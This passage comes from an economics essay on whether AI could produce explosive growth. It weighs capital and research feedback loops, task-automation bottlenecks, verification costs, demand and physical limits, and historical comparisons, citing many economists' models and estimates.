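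Korinek and Suh's dates for AGI are assumptions taken from the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton, who guessed in May 2023 that it was five to 20 years away. Their simulations show what would happen to output if he was right.

The model also implies that the capital loop can start before machines can do everything. Suppose the economy has three units of capital for every unit of labour, and a unit of either does the same amount of any task that both can do. Output is highest when the four units are spread equally across all tasks, so labour can cover a quarter of the tasks. If fewer than a quarter of tasks need people, some people will do tasks that machines could also do. An extra unit of capital then adds as much output as an extra unit of labour, and more capital raises output without diminishing returns.

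This phase ends if automation stalls. Once the economy has nine units of capital per unit of labour, people can cover only a tenth of the tasks, so machines must be able to do more than 90% of them for growth to keep feeding on itself. Korinek and Suh include a scenario in which AI quickly automates a large block of work but leaves a long tail of hard tasks. Wages collapse at first, then capital catches up, labour becomes scarce again and wages rise with output.

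Rapid automation could cause a burst of growth without any feedback loop. Erdil and Besiroglu calculate that if machines made 90% of tasks almost free, output would rise a hundredfold, assuming an elasticity of substitution of one-half. This one-off rise in output would mean growth of 58% a year if spread over ten years, or just under 10% a year over fifty. The hundredfold gain also depends on a practically unlimited supply of machine labour. If AI raised the input to each task only tenfold, output could rise at most tenfold.

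### The research loop

In Charles Jones's equation for ideas, the growth rate of technology A is R / A^β, where R is the number of researchers. Each percentage gain in A makes the next one harder, which explains why a growing number of researchers has produced only steady growth. AI changes this result if it can do research in place of people.

One possibility is that research effort depends on computing power. If C is the number of chips and A is how efficiently the AI software uses them, then the chips can run C × A artificial researchers, and

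growth rate of A = C × A / A^β = C × A^(1−β)

Doubling the software's efficiency doubles the number of AI researchers but makes the next percentage gain 2^β times as hard. Progress speeds up if β is below one, even though research productivity keeps falling. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (Ord, 2026) uses a version that allows for researchers duplicating one another's work, which makes the condition stricter.

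For the American economy as a whole, β is about 3, far too high for growth to feed on itself. AI software has been easier to improve. The estimates that Cunningham and colleagues use imply that both algorithmic efficiency and research effort have roughly tripled each year. With steady growth, research effort must grow β times as fast as efficiency, so β is about one. That is the border between fully automated software research speeding up and fading out, so a small error in either growth rate could change the predicted outcome.

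The other possibility is that research effort depends on output, because richer economies buy more artificial researchers. Aghion and colleagues derive the condition for a Type II explosion in this case. Rearranged into the notation used here, with *a* for the share of production tasks that machines do and *b* for their share of research tasks, it is

*a* + *b*/β > 1

Suppose output rises by 1% and the economy invests the gain in capital for both production and research. Production gets 1% more capital, which raises output by *a*%. Research effort rises by *b*%, which eventually raises technology, and with it output, by *b*/β%. If these two gains add up to more than 1%, each round of investment leads to a larger one, and growth accelerates even though ideas get harder to find.

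Today *a* is about a third, and *b*/β would be at most a third even if machines did all the research, so the sum stays below one. Erdil and Besiroglu assume fully automated research and take 1/β to be 0.32, a figure from Bloom and colleagues, so growth accelerates once *a* passes 0.68. If machines did equal shares of production and research, growth would accelerate once they did more than about three-quarters of both.

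These thresholds assume an elasticity of substitution of one between tasks. If tasks are harder to substitute, Aghion and colleagues find that machines must do all of them, because the tasks left to people hold back the rest. They also doubt that AI would escape the growing difficulty of research. An AI might master far more existing knowledge than a person can, but if good ideas are running out, it would face the same shortage.

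Davidson concluded that explosive growth by 2100 was "plausible but far from certain". According to Erdil and Besiroglu, he gave it a probability of 30% if sufficiently advanced AI arrives. They put the probability of widespread automation followed by explosive growth this century at about 50%. Both estimates depend on whether AI will replace people in nearly all tasks, which economists cannot determine from growth theory.

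### Why output need not become infinite

In a continuous equation, improvements compound at every instant, but a real discovery has to go into a new model or chip before it can speed anything up. Ord calls the time this takes the generation time. He proves that capability can become infinite at a finite date only if the generation time shrinks towards zero quickly enough. If each generation always takes at least a month, even enormous gains per generation produce very fast growth but not infinite capability at a finite date.

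The computer scientist Ray Solomonoff imagined in 1985 that artificial researchers would take over improving chips. If the first doubling of computing speed took two years, the second would take one, because the researchers would think twice as fast, and the infinite series of doublings would end after four years. Chip research has become harder, but this would only slightly delay the end. With β at 0.2, as Bloom and colleagues' figures for chips imply, each doubling would take 57% as long as the last, and the series would end after 4.7 years. This cannot happen because every doubling needs new designs, machinery and factories, which cannot be produced in ever shorter times.

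Suppose an AI company's first loop takes a year, each later loop is 10% shorter than the one before, and each loop raises capability by 20%. With no minimum loop length, infinitely many loops would fit into ten years. If no loop can take less than a month, the company reaches that limit after about nine years. From then on, capability multiplies by about nine every year.

Ord thinks a real acceleration would probably start with growth at the speed of human research, go through a period of rising growth rates, settle at a much faster steady rate and finally plateau. The limits of silicon chips, neural networks or training data might cause the plateau, which could be well below the best possible intelligence. He also shows that nobody can tell from a limited run of accelerating progress whether capability would become infinite by some finite date. For example, if monthly growth rates rose from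 10% to 20% to 30% and kept rising in equal steps, capability would remain finite at every date.

### How strong the research loop is

Writers on AI call the research loop recursive self-improvement. Cunningham and colleagues estimate its strength by asking how much further gain each gain produces. They measure AI capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which the research group Epoch AI builds from scores on many benchmarks. Software that is 1% more efficient adds about 0.065 points to the index. If each point makes research 15% more productive, research effort rises by about 1%. With β equal to one, this produces another 1% gain in efficiency, so the loop just sustains itself. Above 15% per point, progress would accelerate even if companies stopped hiring researchers and buying chips.

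Cunningham and colleagues put the actual productivity gain at about 9% per index point. The index rose by 16 points between Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025, and Claude Opus 4.8. In a 2026 survey, Anthropic's staff estimated that AI made them four times as productive, and a fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point. At the threshold of 15% per point, the gain would have been ninefold. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is too high, which would make the loop weaker. They also think each point adds more than it used to, so the loop is strengthening.

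At 9% per point, an initial gain of 1% leads to a further gain of about 0.6%, which leads to another 0.35%, and so on, for a total of about 2.4%. A loop below the threshold can therefore speed up research a good deal. If each gain led to another half as large, the loop would eventually double the rate of progress from a given growth in staff and computing power, so a doubling of the pace of AI progress would not by itself show that the loop sustains itself.

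Revenue can strengthen the feedback loop, because better AI earns more money, which pays for more chips, which produce better AI. Cunningham and colleagues show that the returns from these channels add up, so a software loop that returned 0.6 and a money loop that returned 0.5 would each be too weak alone to make growth feed on itself, but strong enough together. Todd (2026), in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, reports that the combined revenue of the leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025, and at an eightfold annual rate in 2026.

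One objection to explosive growth that Davidson listed in 2021 was that no part of the economy showed any sign of it. One small part now does, though new industries often grow quickly from almost nothing. Part of the rise in Todd's figures also comes from adding together companies that grow at different rates. OpenAI's revenue has grown three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic's tenfold, so the growth rate of the total rises as Anthropic becomes a larger part of it, even if neither company's growth speeds up. Investors still provide most of the money these companies spend, so the feedback loop depends on expectations as well as sales.

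### Signs that AI is speeding up research

Early evidence came mainly from asking the researchers. METR (2026) reviewed a risk report that Anthropic published in February and judged that the company's staff survey provided little evidence, because the sample was small, the questions were coarse and people find it hard to estimate such effects. METR also objected that the report overlooked the possibility that AI research could speed up substantially before it was fully automated.

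Counts of output can also be a misleading measure of research speed. Anthropic's engineers added about eight times as many lines of code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Thomas Kwa, a researcher at METR, argues that such a large rise in code can come with a much smaller speed-up in research, though some of his colleagues disagree. Work other than writing code limits the gain, as it does with software releases.

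Testing the models directly avoids relying on how productive people feel. According to Cunningham and colleagues, companies' own reports on recent models show that AI generally beats people at optimisation problems that the people had 8 to 40 hours to work on, but solves few complex debugging problems. Anthropic also compared its models' decisions in AI research with those of human researchers. Claude Mythos Preview did better than the humans 64% of the time in April 2026, compared with 50% for the Claude models released in 2025. Such test questions differ from training a real model, and the results are hard to place on a common scale.

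OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing power used to run coding models for its own staff had grown 100-fold in six months. Cunningham and colleagues take this to suggest that AI has become much more valuable in research. They also think that companies still spend much less on running such models than on researchers and experiments, so the rise began from a very low base.

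Evidence on the quality of AI's research is mixed. Cunningham and colleagues cite a 2025 study in which reviewers rated AI's research ideas highly compared with people's, and a 2026 study that found AI weak both at judging which ideas are worth pursuing and at carrying them out.

None of these figures directly measures how much faster AI is improving. Even a clear speed-up might not last, because agents (AI systems that carry out tasks by themselves) may quickly make the easiest improvements and then slow down.

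### Why GDP need not follow soon

Computers can check answers in mathematics and software, so a model can try thousands of approaches and keep the one that works, and developers can train it on the results. Cunningham and colleagues separate "narrow" capabilities, which help to improve AI, from "broad" ones, which raise output across the economy. The feedback loop in AI research needs only the narrow kind, so AI could keep getting better at making AI software efficient while improving slowly at running a hospital or settling a dispute between suppliers. Ord makes the related point that even unlimited computing power might not produce skill in work where the results are hard to score. Broad capabilities could still improve if a narrow system discovered, for example, how to learn a new job from a few examples.

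Aghion and colleagues similarly distinguish thinking from physical work. If physical tasks are essential, an explosion of machine intelligence has only a modest direct effect on output. The effect is large if that intelligence also speeds up the invention of better physical technology, which requires experiments, materials and construction.

In the ideas equation, even a large gain in research raises output slowly. If β is 3 and AI permanently doubled research effort across the whole economy, TFP growth would jump from 1% to 2% a year, then drift back to 1% over several decades as ideas became harder to find. TFP would end up about 26% above its old path. If the doubling affected only fields that make up a tenth of all research, growth would rise by 0.1 percentage points at first, and the eventual gain would be about 3%. These one-off gains would become a growth break only if the loop were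 strong enough to keep raising research effort.

Official statistics would miss some of the early gain. National accounts value most research by what it costs, so a company that makes twice as many discoveries on the same budget adds nothing extra to GDP until it sells something new. A proof of a famous theorem may never lead to a sale. Before it could, engineers would have to find a use for it and firms would have to adopt the result, a process that took decades with steam and electricity.

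Jones, in *AI and Our Economic Future*, thinks it "distinctly possible" that automating intelligence will make growth accelerate, but expects the tasks that remain slow to delay the acceleration. Cunningham and colleagues cite a 2026 survey of more than 5,000 executives, nine in ten of whom said AI had not affected productivity or employment at their firm in the previous three years. On average, the executives expected AI to raise productivity by 1.4% over the next three years, or about half a percentage point a year.

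## What could keep the effect of AI on growth small?

Executives' forecast of half a percentage point a year lies between economists' two best-known estimates from 2024. In *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI*, Daron Acemoglu calculated that AI would raise American TFP by 0.66% over ten years, or 0.07 points a year. Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel estimated 6.8%, or 0.68 points a year. Both papers use the same formula, so the tenfold gap comes entirely from their inputs.

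### One formula, two answers

The formula multiplies the share of GDP in the tasks that AI affects by the average cost saving on those tasks. If AI affects tasks worth 5% of GDP and cuts their cost by 20%, the economy can make the same output with 1% fewer resources, which is a TFP gain of about 1%. In practice economists split both factors:

TFP gain = exposed tasks' share of GDP × share of those worth automating × saving in labour cost × labour's share of cost

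MIT Stone Center's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI on Productivity* lists the two papers' inputs alongside newer ones from *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026), which has three scenarios for the six years to 2030. The newer paper's definitions differ slightly, and it measures cost savings in logarithms, so its values of 0.30, 0.45 and 0.80 mean cost cuts of 26%, 36% and 55%.

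| Input | Acemoglu | Aghion and Bunel | Korinek and colleagues: modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exposed tasks, share of GDP | 20% | 60% | 20% | 30% | 50% |
| Share of those worth automating | 23% | 50% | 20% | 40% | 60% |
| Saving | 27% | 40% | 0.30 | 0.45 | 0.80 |
| Labour's share | 53.5% | 57% | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| TFP gain | 0.66% in 10 years | 6.8% in 10 years | 0.7% in 6 years | 3.1% in 6 years | 13.4% in 6 years |
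| Points a year | 0.07 | 0.68 | 0.12 | 0.51 | 2.10 |

The share of exposed tasks accounts for the largest part of the gap between the 2024 papers, a factor of three, and labour's share accounts for very little of it.

Several of Acemoglu's inputs are out of date. He took the 27% saving from two experiments with early chatbots. In one, an assistant made customer-support staff 14% more productive, and in the other, people finished writing tasks in 40% less time. AI tools now do far more of some jobs. At the upper end of what Demirer, Musolff and Yang found, programmers produce 2.8 times as much code with AI, which cuts the labour behind each piece of code by 64%. The 23% was doubtful from the start, because it came from a study of computer vision, where a firm often has to pay for a custom-built system, and language models need much less tailoring. The 20% reflects judgements about what the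 models of 2023 could do.

If the saving is 64% and his other inputs are unchanged, Acemoglu's ten-year gain rises to 1.6%. If 60% of GDP is also exposed to AI, it rises to 4.7%. But a 64% saving in writing code saves less than 64% in producing software, as the much smaller rise in releases showed, and most jobs have changed less than programming.

Acemoglu's low result has held up better than his inputs. The whole rise in American TFP growth that Li measured has added about 0.7% to TFP in three and a half years, which equals Acemoglu's estimate of the total gain from AI over the decade. AI may not have caused that rise.

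### What the formula leaves out

The formula works for modest changes in what the economy already does. With Acemoglu's labour share, even AI that did every task at no cost would raise TFP by only 53.5%, so no inputs to the formula can produce explosive growth. The formula also leaves out investment. When TFP rises, firms buy more equipment, so with a labour share of 60%, a TFP gain of 0.66% eventually raises output by about 1.1%.

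The formula leaves out new products. A drug that nobody has invented yet has no share of today's GDP, so its weight is zero, however valuable it turns out to be.

The formula's other large omission is faster research. In *Generative AI at the Crossroads*, Baily, Byrne and colleagues (2025) ask whether generative AI resembles the light bulb, the dynamo or the microscope. The light bulb raised productivity as people adopted it, and then the gains stopped. The formula captures gains of this kind. The dynamo made other inventions possible, and the microscope improved the process of discovery. In *AI as an Innovation in the Method of Innovation*, Bontadini, Corrado and colleagues (2025) assume in their estimate for the United States and Europe that AI is both a general-purpose technology and a new way of inventing.

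Small gains in research matter because research drives much of growth. If TFP grows by 1% a year, a 10% increase in effective research effort adds 0.1 points a year at first, which is more than Acemoglu's entire estimate of AI's effect. This addition would shrink as ideas get harder to find, but only slightly over a decade.

### Bottleneck tasks

Other economists accept that AI may do a large share of all work very cheaply but still expect a limited effect on growth, because some tasks will stay slow or costly. These bottlenecks hold back total output however cheap the other tasks become. Charles Jones illustrates this with the space shuttle *Challenger*, according to the Conversable Economist. The shuttle broke apart in 1986 because a rubber seal called an O-ring failed, despite the quality of its other parts. The economist Michael Kremer named his "O-ring theory" of production after the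 accident.

The mathematics depends on the elasticity of substitution. When it is 0.5, and all tasks start out equally important, total output Y follows from the output of each task *y* in a simple way:

1/Y = the average of 1/*y* over all tasks

This works like a journey in stages. The total time is the sum of the times for each stage, so even an infinitely fast train on one stage would not shorten the others.

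Suppose every task starts with an output of 1, so Y is 1, and AI then makes 30% of tasks free. Their terms drop to zero and the average falls to 0.7. If workers stay where they are, output rises to 1/0.7, or 1.43. But the workers who used to do the free tasks can move to the remaining 70%. Each of those tasks then has 1/0.7 times as many workers and produces 1/0.7 times as much, so

Y = 1 / (0.7 × 0.7) ≈ 2.04

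Output roughly doubles once. This adds about 3.6 percentage points to annual growth if it happens over 20 years, or about 7.4 points if it happens over ten. Growth then returns to its old rate unless AI takes over more tasks.

The table repeats the calculation for other shares. The calculation assumes that workers are equally good at every task and that machines supply the free tasks without limit, so the figures are upper bounds.

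| Share of tasks that become free | Workers stay put, elasticity 0.5 | Workers move, elasticity 0.5 | Workers move, elasticity 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 1.4 times | 2.0 times | 1.7 times |
| 50% | 2 times | 4 times | 2.7 times |
| 70% | 3.3 times | 11 times | 5.6 times |
| 90% | 10 times | 100 times | 27 times |

Raising the share of tasks that are automated from 70% to 90% increases output far more than raising it from zero to 70%, because it removes most of the remaining bottlenecks and lets everyone work on the few that are left. In *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, Jones concludes that growth accelerates only after machines have taken over the vast majority of these bottlenecks, which he calls weak links. He notes that people still decide which matrix to invert, even though computers already do the inversion very quickly.

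### Weak links in the American economy

Jones and Christopher Tonetti quantify this argument. They find that with an elasticity of 0.5, making all the work that software now does infinitely productive would raise American GDP by about 2%, which is software's share of the economy. With an elasticity of 0.3, making half of all labour free, roughly the cognitive half, would raise GDP by 18%.

The result depends heavily on that elasticity. At 0.5, free cognitive work raises GDP by 50%, and at 0.75 GDP more than triples. The 18% also assumes that nothing else changes. If the freed workers moved to the tasks that people still do, doubling the labour there, the gain would be about 48% even with an elasticity of 0.3, before any extra investment. This leaves aside how easily office workers could become electricians or nurses, though over decades many of their successors could.

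To study the path over time, Jones and Tonetti built a model in which machines gradually take over tasks in both production and research. They set the elasticity at 0.3 and fitted the model to their estimates of past automation, in which machines did 33% of tasks in 1950 and 81% in 2023. They assumed that people get 0.5% better at their tasks each year. The model has two versions, which differ in how fast machines improve.

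| | AI continues the historical pattern | AI makes the whole economy like the computer industry |
|---|---|---|
| How much faster machines improve than people | 3.6 points a year | 9.5 points a year |
| Growth of income per head, start | 2.0% | 4.2% |
| Growth in 2030 | barely changed | 6.1% |
| Growth in 2040 | barely changed | 9.6% |
| Later | 2.5% in 2075 | income infinite before 2060, unless some tasks always need people |

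In the historical version of Jones and Tonetti's model, average income in 2060 is only 13% higher than it would have been if it had grown at a constant 2% a year. They also model two long-run outcomes. In one, machines eventually do everything and growth explodes. In the other, 3% of tasks always need people and growth falls to 0.5% a year. The two paths are indistinguishable for the next 75 years.

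Weak links delay an explosion even in the computer version. With that version's feedback and a starting growth rate of 4.2%, the formula for hyperbolic growth gives infinite income after about 23 years. In the simulation, it takes nearly 40 years.

The calibration is fragile. The estimates of past automation come from ChatGPT, and if the true pace was half as fast, the measured advantage of machines over people in the private economy falls from 3.6 points a year to 0.1. The historical version is also close to explosive growth, with a feedback index of 0.95 where anything above 1 would be explosive. According to Bayesian Investor's *Weak Links and Limits to Economic Growth* (2026), a later draft has a faster case called "Moore's Law Everywhere", in which growth reaches 13% by 2040. Bayesian Investor expects automation to come sooner than Jones does, and so forecasts growth of at least 30%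 by then.

### Whether automation can outrun the bottlenecks

Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, traces most of the disagreement to how seriously each side takes bottlenecks. A formula in Jones and Tonetti's paper turns much of it into a question about speed. When machines are plentiful and their share of income is steady, automation contributes roughly

growth = *x* / (1 − σ)

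where *x* is the percentage of the tasks still left to people that machines take over each year, and σ is the elasticity. People's share of tasks fell from 67% to 19% between 1950 and 2023, or 1.7% a year. With σ at 0.3, that gives growth of about 2.4% a year. In the computer version *x* is 4%, which gives 5.7%.

Growth of 30% a year would need an *x* of about 21%, twelve times the historical pace. The tasks left to people would halve every three years, and in ten years their share would fall from 19% to below 2%. Explosive growth is therefore still possible despite weak links, but only if automation continues very quickly into the hardest tasks.

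Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, argue that automating AI research could produce explosive growth. In their model, progress in one research field raises the productivity of research in others. Better chips help software researchers, for example, and better software helps chip designers. Higher output also pays for more research in every field. Growth explodes if these feedbacks together are stronger than the tendency of ideas to get harder to find.

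Because the fields are linked, no single field has to be strong enough alone. In a simulation based on recent trends in AI, complete automation of software research and only 5% automation in other fields leads to infinite growth within six years. Davidson and colleagues find that bottlenecks do not overturn this result if task automation advances fast enough, but much depends on that condition. Their model shows that one highly automated field can raise growth in the rest of the economy, but it cannot show that machines will quickly master the hardest tasks in the other fields.

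GATE, Epoch AI's model of the economy, also supports the optimists. In Epoch AI's *AI and explosive growth redux*, growth can exceed 20% a year once AI does 30% of all economically useful tasks, though growth above 30% needs AI to do 50–70% of them. Growth above 20% can be consistent with a one-time doubling of output from the same 30%, because doubling output in four years means growth of almost 20% a year over that period.

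### The conditions for double-digit growth

Ben Moll and Alex Imas accept that AI's capabilities are exploding and doubt that this will bring growth above 10% in the next 10 to 15 years. Moll and Imas point out that an ordinary textbook model produces such growth with innocuous-looking numbers, because automation removes the shortage of labour. In their view, such models quietly assume all of the following:

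- automation is fast and reaches the whole economy;
- people keep spending heavily on the things that machines make;
- somebody buys the output, and firms invest to produce it;
- AI-driven cyberattacks do not destroy much economic value;
- AI automates research, and technology improves explosively.

Rapid growth is less likely if it requires all five conditions, but the conditions are not independent. Machines capable of automating research would probably also automate other work faster, and rapid growth would attract investment. If each condition had an 80% chance, the chance of all five would therefore probably be higher than the 33% implied by independence.

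The last condition is also not strictly necessary, because the capital loop can produce very fast growth without better technology once machines do nearly all the work. Automated research matters mainly as a way to meet the first condition.

Moll and Imas suggest that AI insiders overestimate growth partly because they extrapolate from their own surroundings to the rest of the economy. Programming at an AI company is probably the most favourable case, because its workers know the tools best and computers can check much of their output.

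### Adoption and the cost of checking

Firms adopt AI slowly, which could limit its effect on growth. The Clark Center's *AI and Growth* reports survey results in which most companies using AI were still experimenting or running pilots, and about a third had begun to use it on a larger scale.

Carl Benedikt Frey thinks AI's gains will disappoint mainly because people have to check its work. Unlike search engines and spreadsheets, AI can make up sources and calculations, and its errors can look plausible. Someone with the relevant expertise therefore has to check the output whenever someone is accountable for the result, which Frey calls the verification tax. In April 2026 the New York law firm Sullivan & Cromwell had to answer for a court filing full of citations made up by AI, which opposing lawyers had discovered.

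Suppose a lawyer needs eight hours to draft a document and two to check it. AI cuts the drafting time to zero, but checking now takes six hours because the AI's mistakes are hard to spot. The work takes 40% less time, compared with 80% less if checking had stayed at two hours. If checking took eleven hours, AI would slow the lawyer down.

According to Frey, customer-support staff gained from AI in experiments because their tasks were standardised and the answers were easy to judge. Experienced programmers working on their own projects took 19% longer with the AI tools of early 2025 because they spent time prompting, waiting and correcting. Frey also warns that firms that stop hiring junior lawyers and analysts will eventually run short of people able to check AI's work.

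The programmers' result is now old, and models have improved greatly since. Checking is also a task that machines may take over, and they already do it in mathematics and parts of software. Firms accept human work without checking all of it because they know roughly how often their staff make mistakes. If they learned how often AI makes mistakes, they could check only a sample of its work. This reply is convincing for work with a clear right answer, but weaker in law and medicine, where a mistake may take years to surface and a court will want to hold a person responsible.

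Regulation could slow adoption further. Erdil and Besiroglu consider it among nine objections to explosive growth and conclude that none is decisive. To prevent explosive growth, rules would have to hold almost everywhere, because a country that allowed widespread automation would soon outgrow the others and put pressure on them to follow. But each country's own licensing rules, courts and professional bodies may be enough to delay it by ten years.

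### What people will spend their money on

When a technology becomes cheap, people spend a smaller share of their income on it. The Cambridge economist Diane Coyle makes this point in *Why we won't live in an 'AI economy'* (Bennett School of Public Policy, 2026). In the fifteenth century, a scribe took about two years to copy an illuminated manuscript. Within fifty years of Gutenberg's press, printers were making millions of books a year, but printing is now only 0.5% of British GDP. In the mid-nineteenth century, people had to work three hours to buy an hour of reading light. By the late twentieth century they had to work less than half a second, but electricity generation is only about 2% of GDP.

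Coyle expects the same of AI. As machine-made work becomes nearly free, she expects its share of the economy to shrink and spending to move to things that remain scarce, such as relationships of trust and things made by hand. In her view, growth comes from solving new problems that people care about, and making it even cheaper to solve old ones adds little.

The bottleneck argument also applies to consumption. GDP growth is the average growth of its parts, weighted by their share of spending. If output of machine-made goods grows by 50% a year but these goods make up only 2% of spending, they add one percentage point to GDP growth.

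However, a technology's small share of spending is a poor measure of what it contributes. Most of the British economy would stop without electricity. Those who expect explosive growth can also answer that electricity never did the work that spending moved to. When lighting became cheap, people spent more on doctors and restaurants, and electric motors couldn't replace doctors or cooks. If AI and robots can do each new kind of work as well as the last, people will have fewer things to spend money on that AI and robots can't provide.

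The size of the effect then depends on how much people insist on human work. The elasticity of 0.5 in the earlier table implies that if 30% of tasks stayed human, output could still rise about elevenfold, which over 15 years is growth of 17% a year. With an elasticity of 0.3, growth would be 12% a year. A preference for human teachers, carers and performers would therefore eventually limit growth, but by itself it would not keep growth below 10% a year over Moll and Imas's horizon unless it protected a large share of tasks. Moll and Imas also list messy jobs and scarce physical inputs, which would add to the share that machines cannot produce freely.

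Restrepo, an economist at Yale, questions whether all such work is a bottleneck. He distinguishes bottleneck work, which output needs in order to keep growing, from supplementary work, which might include performing music or running small restaurants. In his model of a world with AGI, computing systems eventually take over all the bottleneck work, people still do some of the supplementary work, and in the long run output grows as fast as computing power. Jones and Tonetti instead assume that every task is essential, which makes growth accelerate slowly in their model.

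### Energy, materials and building time

Even a workforce of machines needs power stations, mines and factories. *The AI Industrial Explosion* estimates how fast a fully automated economy could reproduce itself, using US government input-output tables, which record what each industry buys from the others. Assuming no other improvement in technology, it finds that an economy concentrated on the industries that build more machines could double in about a year.

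That maximum assumes an economy devoted to its own expansion. A reader of the original post objected that this is a peculiar kind of economy, since somebody has to want all those factories, and that rising demand for energy and raw materials would raise prices for everybody else.

Building time imposes a further limit, which a small change to the capital-loop formula makes visible. If new equipment takes T years to build, the machines that start work today came out of the smaller output of T years ago. Growth *g* then satisfies

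*g* = *s* × A / (1 + *g*)^T − δ

With a saving rate *s* of 30%, depreciation δ of 5% a year and annual output per unit of capital A of 1.17, the economy grows 30% a year if equipment can be built instantly. Growth falls to 23% if construction takes one year, just under 20% if it takes two, and 15% if it takes four. A delay as long as the time needed to build a power station can therefore halve the growth rate, even with no shortage of energy or materials. For the economy to double every year with a two-year delay, each dollar of machines would have to produce $4.20 of new machines a year.

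Robots that worked around the clock would shorten building times, and small solar plants are quicker to build than large power stations. Tamay Besiroglu, debating in Asterisk's *The Great Inflection?*, points out that countries catching up with richer ones have grown at double-digit rates many times. Those countries built roads, ports and power grids fast enough to support that growth, using human labour. This makes 10% growth physically credible in the rich world too, if machines could do the work. It offers less support for 30% growth, which no large economy has sustained.

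The total energy available is a distant limit on growth. The Earth receives about 9,000 times as much solar power as people now use from all sources. If energy use rose in step with output at 30% a year, it would be 14 times today's level after ten years and would match the solar power the Earth receives after about 35.

### Buyers, investors and attackers

Some people expect AI to destroy demand by taking away the wages that people spend. Imas read the research behind forecasts of AI and growth and noticed that it seldom covers this possibility, so *Can advanced AI lead to negative economic growth?* looks for the conditions under which the economy could shrink.

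If machines replace workers, the income from production goes to whoever owns the machines. Owners are usually richer and save more, so spending on consumer goods may fall. Total demand still holds up as long as firms borrow those savings and invest them. In the extreme scenario of Korinek and colleagues, labour's share of income drops from 60% to 45% by 2030 and nearly one in five cognitive workers is unemployed, yet GDP grows by 15% a year. High saving helps the capital loop because it pays for more machines.

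A lack of investment could keep the effect small. Firms will keep building only if they expect to sell what the new machines make, and the machines' owners can consume only so much. Knowledge at Wharton's *Can AI Productivity Grow Fast Enough to Justify Big Tech’s Spending?* (2026) reports the finance professor Jessica Wachter's estimate that productivity may have to nearly triple for today's AI investment to pay off. If the investment does not pay off, investors will probably stop funding data centres long before AI has automated most of the economy. Railway tracks stayed in use after investors lost money, but chips wear out or become obsolete much faster.

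The weak links that slow growth also make it vulnerable to cyberattacks. Jones warns that a malicious user could do great damage by using a powerful AI to hack the financial system or a virology laboratory, because breaking one link in a chain is enough. Suppose the elasticity of substitution between tasks is 0.5 and one task accounts for 2% of costs. Making that task free raises total output by 2%, while an attack that cuts it to a tenth of its normal output lowers total output by 15%.

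Cyberattacks would have to cause losses repeatedly to hold growth down. To cut growth from 15% to 5%, they would have to permanently reduce output by nearly 9% every year. Losses on that scale seem unlikely to persist, because AI also finds and repairs security flaws. The response to a single severe attack could slow growth more than the attack itself, if governments and banks kept AI out of the systems that the rest of the economy depends on.

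### Limits to faster research

More researchers help only if they can work on different problems at the same time and combine their results. Standard models assume that each doubling of research effort speeds up progress by the same proportion, however large the effort already is. Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* argues that this is implausible for the enormous numbers of artificial researchers that automation would create. For example, a million copies of an AI may have to wait for the same experiment to finish. The paper concludes that automated research would probably still lead to a technological explosion, but later than standard models imply.

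Automation may also change what researchers work on. *Bridging Distant Ideas* (Bazzichi, Riccaboni and Castellacci, 2026) models firms that choose between combining closely related ideas, which is safer, and combining distant ones, which can produce breakthroughs. In the model, a limited amount of automation leads firms to combine more distant ideas. Beyond a certain point, competitors innovate so quickly that a breakthrough earns profits for only a short time, and firms turn to smaller improvements. Knowledge can still grow faster overall because the small improvements come more often, but in some simulations its growth slows.

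The model's turning point is not based on data, but Bazzichi and colleagues cite a study by Hao and colleagues that found a related pattern in scientific papers from 1980 to 2025. Scientists who used AI published about three times as many papers as those who did not, while the range of topics narrowed by 4.6%. AI may not have caused the whole difference in the number of papers, because people who adopt new tools early may have been more productive anyway. Work on AlphaFold, an AI system that predicts protein structures, suggests that AI can also broaden the range of topics. After its release, researchers did more basic work on proteins whose structures had previously been unknown.

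## How large are the forecasts for AI beside the earlier revolutions?

Published forecasts for AI range from less than 0.1 percentage points of extra growth a year to total growth of 30% a year. Many of those in between would add more percentage points to growth than the Industrial Revolution did, but would multiply the growth rate by much less.

### Three scales for one acceleration

Growth in the richest countries would rise from 2% a year to nearly 30% if it increased by the same ratio as in Clancy's British figures, but only to about 3% if it increased by the same 0.95 percentage points.

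Other periods and other historians' series give different results. The table shows four estimates of the earlier accelerations on both scales. The first three rows cover output per head in England or Britain, and the last covers world population before and after the end of the Ice Age.

| Estimate | Growth before | Growth after | Ratio | 2% times the ratio | 2% plus the same points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
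| Clancy, 1252–1652 and 1850–1913 | 0.07% | 1.02% | 15 | 29% | 3.0% |
| Broadberry, 1086–1700 and 1700–1870 | 0.13% | 0.48% | 3.7 | 7.4% | 2.4% |
| Crafts and Mills, 1270–1663 and 1822–1913 | 0.03% | 1.03% | 34 | 69% | 3.0% |
| Farming era, world population | 0.002% | 0.04% | 20 | 40% | 2.04% |

The additive scale always gives between 2% and 3%, while the ratio gives 7% to 69%. The ratio is so unstable that Crafts and Mills's range for the medieval growth rate, 0.00% to 0.06%, allows any ratio from 17 upwards.

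How much richer people become depends on how many percentage points are added to the growth rate and how long the increase lasts. Over a century, raising growth from 0.07% to 1.02% makes income 2.6 times as high as it would have been, and raising it from 2% to 2.95% makes income 2.5 times as high. Raising it from 2% to 29% for a century would make income more than ten billion times as high. Comparing growth rates by their ratio therefore treats the first and third cases as equal, although the third could not happen.

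In Marginal Revolution's *The economic impact of AI* (2023), the economist Tyler Cowen judged the Industrial Revolution by its growth rates. He called British growth rates during the period "hardly astonishing" and concluded that AI will most likely raise growth by a noticeable but not shocking amount. This is a fair reading of how a second Industrial Revolution would appear in the statistics, but it does not show that AI will resemble the first one.

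The ratio makes sense for someone who thinks growth rates multiply, as in Hanson's growth modes or a strong feedback loop. Such a theory gives a reason to expect a large multiple, but the size of the multiple has to come from the theory too.

### Clancy's measure and its weak points

Clancy's own measure, which scales the British rise by how much growth varied from year to year, is in its simplest form

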